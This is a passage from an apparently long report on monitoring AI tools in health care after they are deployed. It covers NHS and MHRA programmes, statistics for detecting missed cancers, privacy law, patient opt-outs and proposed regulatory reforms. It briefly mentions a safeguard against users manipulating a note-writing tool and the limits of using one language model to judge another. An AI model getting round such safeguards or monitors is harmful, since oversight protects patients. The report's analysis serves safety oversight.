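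The second phase of the Airlock tested these ideas on several products. NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes. The tool's plan covers changes to the model's instructions, its reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. Monitoring tracks how often summaries contain invented information, whether the patient's record supports their statements and whether they leave anything out. Under the plan, an update can go ahead only if it passes agreed checks on these same measures.

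Measuring the quality of summaries is harder than counting recalls. Software can score summaries automatically, but the MHRA found that using one language model to judge another was not enough on its own. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants at a February 2026 workshop warned that the judging model might have the same blind spots as the tool.

Clinicians could check the summaries instead, but this would take a long time. Suppose an update increased the share of summaries with invented information from 2% to 3%. Clinicians would have to read about 3,800 summaries from each version to detect the rise reliably, according to the formula used earlier for breast screening. At three minutes each, this would take about 380 hours. Comparing both versions on the same patients could reduce the number of summaries needed, but probably not enough for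 a hospital to repeat the check after every small update.

### Where an agreed update should end

Participants at the February workshop agreed that a plan should not let a manufacturer change what a device is for or move it into a higher risk class. Many other changes were harder to classify. Most participants thought a plan could include small changes to a language model's instructions, but that replacing the model with a different version would usually need a new assessment. Safe Summarisation's plan did include changes to the underlying model, though. According to the MHRA's programme report, the importance of such a change depends partly on how similar the new model is to the old one.

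A change in staff duties can matter more than a change in the software. DeepX, which makes a tool for assessing possible skin cancers, explored whether a plan could gradually reduce how often clinicians had to confirm the tool's results. The model would stay the same, but its errors would be more likely to reach patients. The MHRA suggests monitoring how long clinicians spend reviewing AI output and how much they edit it. Shorter reviews may mean that staff are less careful or that the output has improved.

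The effects of small updates can also add up. If each update can pass while lowering sensitivity by up to one percentage point, five updates could lower it from 90% to 85%. Participants wanted manufacturers to track the combined effect. One simple way would be to compare every new version with the originally approved version as well as the previous one.

Some products have too few patients for this kind of monitoring. Eye2Gene looks for inherited eye diseases so rare that any one hospital sees few cases, and genetic tests are often inconclusive. DeepX faced a shortage of British images of darker skin. Participants supported retraining its tool if monitoring showed that it worked less well for some groups, but did not settle whether foreign or computer-generated images would be acceptable evidence.

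Reversing an update can also be difficult, and a hospital may struggle to manage without AI if it has changed its staffing and routines since introducing it. Participants thought a plan should cover when a hospital would go back to an earlier version and how it would tell users.

No one tested the full cycle on a live tool, from an alert to an update, a check and, if necessary, a reversal. DeepX and Eye2Gene took part only in workshop discussions. Safe Summarisation went through the Airlock's "real-world testing", but this used old or synthetic data and did not affect patients' care.

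Results from another product, the note-writing tool TORTUS, show why live testing matters. TORTUS has a safeguard meant to stop users from manipulating it into doing things outside its approved purpose. The safeguard worked in virtual tests but made no significant difference in later real-world tests, because users were not trying to manipulate the tool. Even so, about 39% of the notes it produced without active safeguards contained possible out-of-scope content.

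### What hospitals do now

Routine monitoring is usually much simpler than FAMOS. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring AI, mainly because their projects were still at an early stage. Those who had evaluated a tool most often compared its results with radiologists' reports by hand. Only one described using software to read the reports.

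These radiologists were probably more interested in monitoring than most, because the researchers chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of them. Even so, many said they lacked the time to monitor AI properly. One had done the work without pay or time set aside for it. Another said the supplier had offered no advice on monitoring and no way to send feedback.

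Some hospitals give radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the AI. One radiologist pointed out that people often click when they see an error but not when the result is normal, so the count depends on who clicks as well as on how well the tool works. Software that compares every AI result with the radiologist's final report would avoid this, though it can misread an ambiguous report.

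Chow and colleagues describe a Danish-led review of published methods for monitoring clinical AI. The review, by Andersen and colleagues, found many opinion papers and simulations, but few studies of monitoring in real use and little guidance on how to put the methods into practice. FAMOS is another simulation study.

A few organisations have gone further. Luis and colleagues cite the Mayo Clinic in the United States, which uses automatic alerts and dashboards to check how often staff use its AI tools, how the tools fail and whether the incoming data have changed. They also cite monitoring programmes at Stanford and at Unilabs, a European diagnostics company. The Vanderbilt system that Embí described includes teams who respond to problems. Neither FAMOS nor the Airlock tested such teams in live care.

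National figures suggest that American hospitals monitor AI more widely, but the survey questions were broad. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed an American Hospital Association survey for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. ASTP, the government office that published the analysis, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient record systems in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that 79% of those hospitals had carried out "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital that had checked a tool only once, a month after installing it, could truthfully have answered yes.

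Conteh and colleagues give a lower figure of 58.1%, which they attribute to a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues. The two figures may come from the same survey but use different denominators, since 71% of hospitals have predictive AI, and 79% of those is about 56% of all hospitals. The government figure is safer to use because Conteh and colleagues are careless with some other percentages, at one point describing 47.4% of hospitals as a majority.

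The 2024 survey went to all 4,376 nonfederal general hospitals in the US, but only 2,253 responded, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. One person answered for each hospital and may not have known what every department did.

The monitoring figures also cover only predictive AI, and hospitals' use of AI has changed quickly since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. By then, 73% used AI to write notes from recordings of consultations, the most common use of AI in the survey.

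## Privacy law, opt-outs and public consent

To find the cancers an AI tool missed, someone has to match the scans it analysed to later diagnoses by NHS number. They usually do this without asking the patients, some of whom will have moved or died. British and European law allow this in some circumstances, but lawmakers wrote many of the rules with medicines, implants or research in mind.

### Two permissions to use a record

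In Britain, anyone who uses identifiable records to check a tool's safety must comply with both data protection law and the law of confidentiality. The main data protection law is the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It prohibits the use of health data unless one of several grounds applies. One ground, in its *Chapter II Principles*, covers work necessary for public health, including keeping health care, medicines and medical devices safe. Because this ground includes health care in general, it should extend to note-writing tools that the MHRA does not class as devices. A passage in the GDPR's preamble, reproduced in Prighter's *Processing of Special Category Data in Public Health Sector*, confirms that such work may go ahead without patients' consent.

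This ground applies only if national law supports it and protects patients, for example through professional secrecy. Ireland copied the ground almost word for word, including its reference to devices, into its *Data Protection Act 2018*. The British act of the same name has a more general condition. The work must serve the public interest in public health, and the person responsible must be a health professional or owe a duty of confidentiality.

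A doctor who meets the GDPR's conditions still has a duty to keep patients' information private. The Health Research Authority's *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?* explains that staff cannot normally disclose what they learned in confidence without the patient's consent. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows an exception for medical purposes where anonymous data would not be enough and asking everyone for consent is impractical. An applicant explains why it needs the records, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group advises whether the public interest justifies their use. The Health Research Authority then decides research applications, and the health secretary decides the rest.

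### Where AI monitoring falls

*The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002*, which set out the detailed rules for England and Wales, allow NHS staff to use confidential records to monitor "adverse reactions to vaccines and medicines" without applying for approval each time. The same list of permitted uses does not mention devices. It does include "other risks to public health", which arguably covers a program that misses tumours at 50 hospitals, but a cautious NHS lawyer might not want to rely on that phrase.

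A separate rule for cancer lets approved bodies use the records of patients referred for its diagnosis or treatment to audit their care and outcomes. The cancer registries operate under this rule. It might cover a man whose GP sends him for a chest X-ray because of a suspicious cough, but it less clearly covers a healthy woman whom the screening programme invites for a mammogram, since she may not count as having been referred.

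Most AI monitoring that uses identifiable records would therefore probably need section 251 approval or an order from ministers. The 2002 Regulations let approved projects link information from several sources and monitor NHS care, and AI monitoring would involve both. The people running a project must remove identifying details where practical and review at least once a year whether they still need confidential data.

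Who gives the approval depends on whether the project is research, and the usual test is its purpose. Service evaluation measures how well a service is working, while research is meant to produce knowledge that applies elsewhere. An ethics committee must approve research before the Health Research Authority can give section 251 support. AI monitoring often serves both purposes. For example, charting one product's errors at 100 hospitals helps evaluate care at those hospitals and helps other hospitals decide whether to buy the product. The table applies the test to some typical tasks.

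| Task | Likely position in England |
|---|---|
| A hospital charts how often its AI flags scans | Service evaluation, and no identifiable data has to leave the hospital |
| A national team links AI-read scans to the cancer registry each month to count misses | Service evaluation, with approval from the health secretary or under a ministerial direction |
| A university compares two versions of a tool and publishes the result | Probably research |
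| Hospitals withhold some alerts at random | Research |
| A supplier receives the missed cases to retrain its model | Unclear, because this improves a product as well as checking care |

Ministers can avoid case-by-case approval by directing NHS England to collect the data. *Summary of Outcomes and Registries Directions 2024* (Gray, 2024) describes how they did this for device safety. The national registry of serious injuries, which a university had run with section 251 approval, moved to NHS England under the new directions. A registry of implants also operates under them. Every organisation that provides NHS-funded care must report the higher-risk implants it uses, along with the patient, the operation and the clinician, according to NHS England's *Medical Devices Outcomes Registry (MDOR)*. By the end of 2025 the implant registry held records of about 2.6 million devices, according to NHS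 England's *Outcomes and Registries Programme*.

AI software is not an implant, so this registry does not cover it. But the directions have a broad purpose of improving safety and outcomes, and ministers add each new collection by publishing a specification. They could probably add AI tools this way without a new act of Parliament.

Part 4 of the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 also allows regulations that require anyone who provides services relating to devices to hand over information, and that override the duty of confidentiality. The act refers to information about people who "receive or are treated with" a device, and a court might doubt that patients are treated with a program when it reads their X-rays. The act also covers the safety and performance of devices in general, so this doubt probably would not stop the power from being used for AI, but regulations for AI should settle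 it. The regulations would not cover note-writing tools that are not devices.

### The European Health Data Space

A clearer rule is coming in the EU. The European Health Data Space Regulation, published in March 2025, covers secondary use, which is the use of health data for purposes other than the patient's own care. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* lists research, patient safety, official statistics and regulatory work among the permitted purposes. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, quotes clauses that cover the quality and safety of medical devices, and training and testing. Checking an AI device after sale is therefore a permitted purpose in its own right, with no need to argue that it is similar to monitoring drug reactions.

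Anyone who wants the data will apply to a national health data access body. If the access body approves the project, it issues a data permit, and the hospitals and registries that hold the data must supply it, according to SPMS (2025), a Portuguese health ministry body. The analyst works on the access body's secure computer system. Under the text published by the European Union (2025), only people named in the permit may enter that system, which must log their activity and keep the logs for at least a year. The access body checks every download so that only non-personal data leaves the system.

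Permits may be slow to obtain because, even under the simplified procedure for trusted data holders, the holder has two months to assess an application and the access body has another two to decide. A supplier that updates its tool every three months could replace a faulty version before an investigator saw any data. A monitoring team would do better to get one permit for a continuing supply of data than to apply after each alarm.

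People can opt out of secondary use of their health data. A country may make an exception for public bodies, and those working for them, if they need the data for purposes such as public health and cannot get it in time by other means. A regulator could then examine the records of people who had opted out, but a manufacturer could not. Opting out also does not affect permits already issued, so patients would remain in a study already under way.

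The data holders' duties do not start until 2029, and the European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical requirements for the secure systems. Denmark, Finland and Sweden are EU members, while Norway would adopt the rules through its agreement with the EU. Britain is outside the EU, but the Regulation lets other countries join the data network if they give users in the EU equivalent access to their own records.

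The Nordic countries have similar registers but different rules for using them. Finland is closest to the European model. A 2019 law created Findata, a single authority that issues permits for data from several registers, although researchers have complained about its fees and delays. Norway also handles applications for its national health registers through one service. In Denmark, approved researchers analyse coded records on government servers, and a study that uses only register data generally needs neither consent nor approval from an ethics committee. Swedish researchers need ethical approval, and then each authority or region that holds data decides whether secrecy rules allow its release, so a single refusal could stall a study of an AI tool in several regions.

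Sharing records between countries is even harder. Those monitoring AI could instead share only results, as in the Nordic study of clots after Covid-19 vaccination, if each country recorded the tool and its version in the same way.

### Three English data projects that lost trust

The law in England has often allowed officials to do more with patient data than the public trusted them to do. In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a plan to copy GP records into a national database and link them to hospital records. It paused the scheme in February 2014, after complaints that many households had not received the leaflet explaining it, and closed it in 2016. Since May 2018, patients in England have had a single national opt-out from the use of their confidential records for research and planning.

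The government tried again on 12 May 2021 with a new central collection of GP data, and gave patients six weeks to opt out before it started. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) counted 1,339,862 opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June. The share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%, and reached 5.39% by November. The government postponed the collection, but the opt-outs stayed in force.

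A dispute in 2025 concerned data that the NHS already had. Researchers at two London universities had trained Foresight, an AI model that predicts patients' future health, on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, using NHS England's secure system. But the GP data in those records had been collected for Covid-19 research, and a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs (RCGP) said nobody had told it about this use. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that NHS England then paused the work. In a statement, RCGP (2025) supported calls for NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator.

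The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to that regulator that NHS England could not show it had followed its own procedure for approving the project. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the project as paused and stresses its strict privacy standards. Foresight's secure system may have protected patients' identities, but the GPs objected to the purpose. A body that monitored AI with records collected for something else could face the same objection, however good its security.

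### How opt-outs can hide harm

On 31 May 2026, 5.62% of patients in England, well over three million people, had a national opt-out, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. If they were a random sample, the loss would hardly matter. The breast screening comparison that needed 215,000 women per group would need about 228,000, which would take England a few more days of screening. In a similar example from Tazare and colleagues, random opt-outs of 5% reduce a study's power from 80% to 78%, and random opt-outs of 20% reduce it to 71%.

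People do not opt out at random. In June 2021 the rate was 1.4% for children under ten and 6.4% for people in their thirties. It was 2.3% in Doncaster and 11.4% in Oldham, and had no clear link to how poor an area was. Because these figures cover one characteristic at a time, nobody outside the NHS can tell from them whether, say, Oldham's opt-outs are concentrated in one ethnic group or among people with a particular illness.

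Suppose an AI tool reads the scans of 2,000 patients from a minority that was rare in its training data. Radiologists working alone would miss 6 cancers in a group this size, but with the tool they miss 12. Complete records would give an analyst fairly good evidence of a problem, because chance alone would produce 12 or more misses only about 2% of the time. If a random half of the group opts out, the analyst will typically see 6 misses where 3 were expected. The miss rate is still double, but chance alone would produce 6 or more misses about 8% of the time, so the increase would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

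Opt-outs can also hide the harm completely. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 patients opt out, including 9 of the 12 whose cancers were missed, because those patients have the most reason to distrust the hospital. The remaining 1,000 patients have 3 missed cancers, which is the normal rate. Under English rules, this can happen even when patients opt out long after the scan. NHS Digital guidance states that an opted-out patient's full record is removed before any release to which the opt-out applies. The analyst learns how many patients were removed but not which ones.

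A comparison group helps reduce bias from opt-outs. In a simulation of 10 million people, Tazare and colleagues found that opt-outs left the estimated link between a condition and a cancer unbiased if opting out depended on only one of the two. If patients with missed cancers opt out equally often whether or not AI read their scans, the ratio of missed-cancer rates between the groups will be about right, though both rates will be too low. The comparison fails if news of a faulty AI tool prompts only the patients it harmed to opt out.

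The campaign group medConfidential (2026) disputes that opt-outs do much damage in practice. It argues that researchers would have said so loudly if opt-outs from sharing GP data had materially affected the national pandemic dataset. This is reasonable for large national studies, where losing a few per cent of patients makes little difference. The argument is much weaker for a small group of patients at a few hospitals, and analysts often cannot check the effect of opt-outs because they would need the data that patients withdrew.

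The legal route affects which patients' data a monitor can see. The Health Research Authority, in its *Guidance for CAG applicants*, expects projects with section 251 support to apply the national opt-out. By contrast, according to a government reply to a petition, copied on repetition.me, the opt-out does not cover one national data store because ministers have directed NHS England to process the data. A registry of AI use set up under a similar direction could probably include everyone. That would make it better for finding harm to small groups, but would override a choice that millions of people have made.

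### Analysis without seeing the records

Engineers have found ways to protect patients while still using their data, and OpenSAFELY is the best-known British example. A team at the University of Oxford built it with partners in 2020 for research on Covid-19. A researcher first writes an analysis program and tests it on made-up records. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on real GP records, stripped of names and NHS numbers, inside the data centres of the companies that already store them. Before releasing the resulting tables, staff check them for anything that could identify a patient. The platform also publishes the programs, so outsiders can see what each researcher did. This addresses the complaint about Foresight more directly than encryption does.

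The drawback is that the researcher can't look at individual cases. The Finnish narcolepsy team did so to confirm diagnoses, and breast screening readers do so to identify obvious misses. A platform could solve this by sending a list of coded cases back to each hospital, where staff with the right to see the images could review them. But GP records do not contain mammograms or the AI's output, so hospitals would have to supply those first.

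Analysts can also link records from different organisations without exchanging NHS numbers. A hospital and a cancer registry, for example, each apply the same formula and secret key to their patients' NHS numbers. A given number always produces the same code, and nobody without the key can turn the code back into the number. A separate team then matches the codes without learning whose they are.

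One wrong digit, however, produces a completely different code. Someone with the names and birth dates might notice that two records belong to the same person, but the matching team cannot, so a patient whose cancer record fails to match is counted as not having cancer. Suppose a hospital misses 100 cancers a year and 5% of links fail, so the analyst sees 95. The hospital then installs an AI tool along with new software that records NHS numbers badly. Misses rise to 120, but 20% of links now fail, so the analyst sees 96. To guard against this, the team needs to publish the share of records that match at each hospital and investigate when it changes.

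Hiding small counts protects patients' privacy but can also conceal safety problems. If a published table shows one woman in her forties with a rare cancer in a small town, her neighbours may recognise her. A common rule for NHS hospital statistics therefore hides counts from 1 to 7 and rounds larger ones to the nearest five. In the Finnish vaccine study, this rule would have rounded the number of vaccinated children with narcolepsy to 45 and hidden the number of unvaccinated children with it, which was 7. Readers could not have calculated that vaccinated children had nearly 13 times the risk.

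Rare harm from AI would often fall below the same limit. A screening service the size of Nottingham's sees about 1,200 women a year from a group that makes up 5% of its patients. At 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, it would expect three or four in that group. If the rate doubled, it would expect about seven, and the table would probably be blank both before and after the increase.

Hiding small numbers to protect privacy can also conceal a large national total if hospitals do it before their counts are added up. If 50 hospitals each have three missed cancers and hide that number, the national team receives 50 blanks and cannot calculate the total of 150. Federated systems such as FAMOS need a rule to prevent this. Hospitals could send exact counts to a small team bound by confidentiality, which would hide small numbers only when it published the results.

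That team could also run a risk-adjusted CUSUM on the full data and announce only that the score had crossed its limit. It should not publish the score every day, because each death makes the score jump and readers could work out when a patient had died. Announcing only the alarm protects patients' privacy well, but doctors elsewhere would have to trust an alarm they could not check.

### What the public accepts

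Surveys suggest that most people accept some reuse of their records, with conditions. In May 2026 Understanding Patient Data surveyed 1,279 adults across the UK, and 89% were comfortable with the use of their own data, although 49% said it depended on the situation. 45% supported its use for research, 43% for planning services and 35% for developing AI and other digital tools. About half supported NHS partnerships with universities and research bodies, and 35% supported partnerships with technology companies. Confidence that the NHS keeps data secure had fallen from 58% to 52% in less than a year.

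None of those purposes is quite the same as checking whether an AI tool harms patients, so the survey gives only indirect evidence of how people would view such checks. People who dislike the use of their records to build AI might well approve of using them to catch its mistakes. The survey does suggest that people would care who did the checking, and that a supplier examining its own product would start with less goodwill than a university.

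The survey also shows that many people misunderstand the opt-out. Some 27% believed they had opted out, about five times the official rate, and 36% did not know they could opt out. Understanding Patient Data reports that people who have opted out are more confident than average in NHS data security, and concludes that opting out reflects caution more than opposition. But at most about one in five of the respondents who said they had opted out can really have done so, so the finding is mainly about people who wrongly believe they have opted out. If they discovered the mistake, the true rate could rise sharply.

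### Objections to a central platform

The argument about central data in England now focuses on the NHS Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies under a £330 million contract. The platform brings together information that NHS organisations hold separately. Critics object to the supplier, to outsiders' access to records and to the lack of an opt-out. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people have filed formal objections under data protection law.

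The objection about access turned out to be partly right. Some contractors' staff could see identifiable patient information in the part of the platform that holds national data, although NHS England had stated in its privacy assessment that only NHS staff could. The National Data Guardian (2026), an independent official who advises on the use of health data, had reviewed the assessment without knowing this. NHS England admitted that the assessment was wrong and apologised, but said that the contractors worked under its direction and needed access for specific technical tasks. The Guardian could not verify that the access was necessary but still supports the platform's aims, and argues that any such programme must be a "trust project" before it is a technical one.

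Supporters also reply that the platform improves care. According to NHS figures reported in *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026), its hospital software has cut delays by up to 28%. But *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 29 of the trusts the NHS had listed as benefiting said they did not use the platform. In November 2026 the government confirmed that Palantir would stay until March 2029. The doctors' association DAUK (*Palantir*, 2026) called this a missed opportunity and, with other campaigners, wants ministers to plan for the company's departure now.

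Mistrust of a supplier can damage monitoring that doesn't use the supplier's software. James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs in a letter in August 2026 that opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months, and blamed media interest in Palantir (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). He also wrote that the opt-out rate before the 2021 surge was below 1%, which conflicts with the 2.77% that Tazare and colleagues took from NHS data. The recent rise is only about 0.1% of the population, too small to affect most studies. But the opt-out covers research and planning generally, so a patient who uses it to protest against Palantir is also excluded from studies that don't use the company's software.

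GPs can also withhold data. *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* (Tonkin, 2026) reports that the doctors' union asked practices in England to stop sharing patient information with outside organisations during May 2026. The dispute was about the GP contract, not privacy, but a safety monitor that relied on agreements to share this data would still have lost it.

Leaving all records in the hospitals would answer many of the objections to a central platform, but it would make missed cancers hard to trace. A narrow registry would be a better compromise. For each scan, it would need the patient's coded NHS number, the date, the hospital, the tool and version, and the tool's recommendation. Analysts could then link these entries to the cancer registry. The new registry would hold far less than a full medical record, and less than the NHS already collects about each hip replacement. If ministers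 denied patients an opt-out so that the registry could detect harm to small groups, they would need to say so openly before it started and name every organisation that could see the data.

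## Who should monitor, and the British reforms

A registry of AI use would need someone to run it, look for problems and act on them. British law makes manufacturers mainly responsible for monitoring their products, but they rarely learn what happens to the patients. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules, including who should do what once a tool is in use. Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye doctor, chaired it, with Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, as deputy. The Commission was independent, but MHRA staff ran its secretariat, and it went on to recommend more powers for the MHRA.

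### What the Commission heard

The Commission asked for evidence between 19 December 2025 and 2 February 2026 and received 761 responses. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), about two thirds came from individuals, mainly patients, members of the public and health professionals. The rest came from organisations such as hospitals, charities and AI companies.

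Sixty-five percent of respondents disagreed that the current rules on post-market surveillance were sufficient. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* presents this as a call for more surveillance. That is only roughly right, because a patient who thought the rules were weak and a manufacturer who thought they were unclear could both have disagreed.

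The respondents also chose themselves, so the 65% doesn't measure public opinion. If people who disliked the rules were three times as likely to respond as people content with them, the result would be the same even if only 38% of the population disliked them. Collecting more responses in the same way would not fix this bias.

In every main group, between 61% and 68% of respondents thought the surveillance rules were insufficient, and this agreement is more informative than the total. Only 23% of industry respondents thought the current rules were enough, even though they would bear much of the cost of stricter ones.

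The written answers are also useful because even a gap that only a few people mention can be real. Some health professionals did not know that the Yellow Card scheme covers devices, including those that use AI. Respondents suggested guidance on what to report and a national system for AI incidents that could detect the same fault at several hospitals.

The Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, also ran workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). An earlier research report from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare gives the number as 75. Over three sessions, participants heard from experts and discussed real uses of AI. They put accuracy first, and also wanted human oversight, rules in proportion to the risk,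 and assurance that no group would receive worse care. They thought regulators should not rely only on checks before sale.

Workshops like these can show what people want after they have had time to learn about a subject and argue about it, but not how many people in the country agree. Even in a random sample of 78, a result of 50% could be wrong by 11 percentage points in either direction, and a minority that makes up 5% of the population would have about four participants. The choice of experts and examples may also have influenced the conclusions.

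A third exercise involved only 26 people: 11 young people, 9 unpaid carers and 6 people with a learning disability. They expected active surveillance and a way to halt a tool that was causing harm. The young people wanted developers to learn from errors, but without wider access to identifiable records. That condition is hard to meet because finding a missed cancer usually requires linking one person's records.

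### The recommendations of 10 September 2026

The Commission made 44 recommendations. Its main conclusion was that AI devices need monitoring throughout their working life, because a single check before sale can't show how they will perform later.

Its boldest proposal is staged authorisation, which it compared to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective. HTN reports that the first hospitals to use such a model would have to show they were ready to manage AI.

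A supervised stage would probably catch obvious faults. In London, Kelly and colleagues needed only about two weeks to find that their mammography program's threshold was wrong. Rare harms would be harder to detect. Three breast screening services the size of Nottingham's would screen about 72,000 women with a new tool in a year. A comparison with the same number of women screened without the tool could reliably detect a rise from 3.0 to about 3.9 interval cancers per 1,000, but nothing smaller, and would need three years of follow-up. A tool could therefore pass its supervised stage and still miss more cancers than the readers it assists.

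*MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the Commission wants the MHRA to introduce ways to identify AI devices, including their version, once hospitals are using them. This is the most useful recommendation for anyone who works with linked records, because analysts could then check whether outcomes changed after an update. They might still not know which patients' scans the tool had read.

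Another recommendation could incidentally supply that missing detail. Patients told the Commission that they want to know when AI is used in their care. If hospitals told each patient individually, they would need to record each use, and those entries could serve as exposure records. A waiting-room poster would be much cheaper but wouldn't create these records.

The Commission also recommended more regular performance reports, clearer ways for manufacturers to report a decline in performance, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme. The public should be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, much as they can already look up suspected side effects of a medicine. This would improve on the current register, which does not disclose device names. But incident counts would mislead people unless the MHRA also published how often hospitals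 used each device.

Manufacturers that break the rules would face fines. Even ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, argues that regulation can't keep competition fair without credible penalties in proportion to the risk. It adds that enforcement has been especially hard to see among products that manufacturers themselves declare low-risk. If the MHRA fined companies only for hiding known faults, companies could benefit from not looking for them, so it would also need to penalise those that fail to monitor their products.

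### Promises and working systems

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out first steps for each. Accepting them all commits ministers to less than it appears to, because some require very little. Of the five that Robinson quotes, one is for the MHRA to "consider" a new approach and another is for it to "continue" adjusting surveillance to risk. The recommendation on identifying devices is much firmer, because people will be able to see whether the MHRA has carried it out.

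The dates below come mainly from the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

| Commitment | Promised date | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By December 2026 | Apparently not yet published |
| AI Airlock Phase 3 | First companies chosen in November 2026 | At the selection stage or just past it |
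| Consultation on which AI products count as devices, and their risk classes | 2027 | Not due |
| Timetable and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 | Not due |
| Staged authorisation | Timetable to set this | Government "exploring" the idea |

The MHRA's draft guidance is not due until the end of the month. Separate draft regulations would give predetermined change control plans a legal basis. *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that ministers expected to adopt these regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, if Parliament agrees.

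AI Airlock Phase 3 is the commitment closest to monitoring. Earlier phases explored several regulatory problems, while this one will concentrate on surveillance and managing devices throughout their life. Developers will work with regulators and health care organisations on real products, and the programme has three more years of government funding. In Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), Denniston says it puts the Commission's approach into action "from day one". But it is a trial for companies that apply to join. It doesn't monitor the tools most hospitals already use, and companies that suspect a problem with their product may be less likely to apply.

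The consultation on classification could matter more in the end. The Commission found that many AI products are in the lowest risk class because their makers put them there, and that some may need more oversight before hospitals use them. It also wants a clearer definition of a medical device, which could bring some note-writing tools back under the device rules a few years after the MHRA confirmed in July 2026 that many fell outside them.

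Other plans are further off. The MHRA's strategy for 2030 includes a Centre for AI and Digital Health and better data for tracing devices, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). The MHRA's guide for patients, hospitals and companies, *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), describes what the recommendations "could mean in practice". None of the reforms has yet given Britain a national system for monitoring AI tools in everyday care.

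### What suppliers can see

The manufacturer has a strong claim to do the monitoring because it knows the product best. It has the old versions, the test data and the engineers who can reproduce and correct a fault. It may also have data from more hospitals than any of its customers. Suppose a company supplies 50 hospitals and tracks the share of scans its tool flags at each. If one hospital's rate jumps while the other 49 stay level, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If all 50 jump on the day of an update, the update is probably the cause. A single hospital couldn't distinguish these cases using only its own rate.

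It is also efficient for one team at the company to build a monitor for all 50 hospitals. The company can recover the cost through its prices and correct a fault at every hospital at once.

The company usually lacks the diagnoses, which it would have to get from hospitals or registries. Many people who responded to the Commission worried that surveillance would give companies inappropriate access to confidential records. The company also has a commercial reason to explain away bad results, or to choose a method that rarely produces them. If it goes out of business, its monitoring stops, but hospitals may still be using the tool.

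### Leaving it to hospitals

A hospital can examine its own patients' scans and notes without sending identifiable data anywhere. Its staff know when a scanner has been upgraded or half the radiologists are new. They can also switch the tool off the day they learn of a problem, which is a good reason to tell the hospital first. Since the hospital chose to use the tool on its patients, it can't reasonably leave their safety entirely to the seller.

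Norwegian guidance follows this reasoning and makes the health organisation responsible for monitoring. This suits Norway fairly well, because state-owned regional authorities run the hospitals and could share specialist staff between them. Even there, a hospital that takes responsibility for a scan-reading tool needs the national cancer registry's cooperation to learn about cancers that other hospitals diagnose.

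In England the same rule would fall on individual trusts, whose size and skills vary widely. Suppose 120 trusts each used 20 AI tools and spent half a day a week monitoring each tool. Each trust would need the equivalent of two full-time staff, or 240 nationally, many of them checking the same products. When the Commission reported, Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. Many of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed lacked time for monitoring, which suggests that this doubt is justified.

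Hospitals could pay a specialist company instead. Newton's Tree, which makes the FAMOS monitoring system, monitors AI in live NHS use every day, according to its chief executive, Haris Shuaib. He also says that performance can change once a tool is in routine use. His claims go further than the published FAMOS study, which used old X-rays. But he gave no figures, and the company benefits if hospitals believe they need its product.

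To help hospitals prepare, the Commission recommended an "AI readiness toolbox" and a shared collection of methods that other hospitals have found useful. These should save staff some time but would not increase the number of staff.

### A national service

An independent national service could monitor every hospital and every product. It could compare rival tools, which no supplier can do fairly, and link their use to the cancer and death registers. With data on far more patients, it could also detect a rise in missed cancers years sooner than a single hospital could.

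Independence matters because both hospitals and companies can explain away bad news. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust repeatedly blamed its mortality alerts on clinical coding. An outside team that neither sells the product nor runs the hospital would have less reason to accept a convenient explanation.

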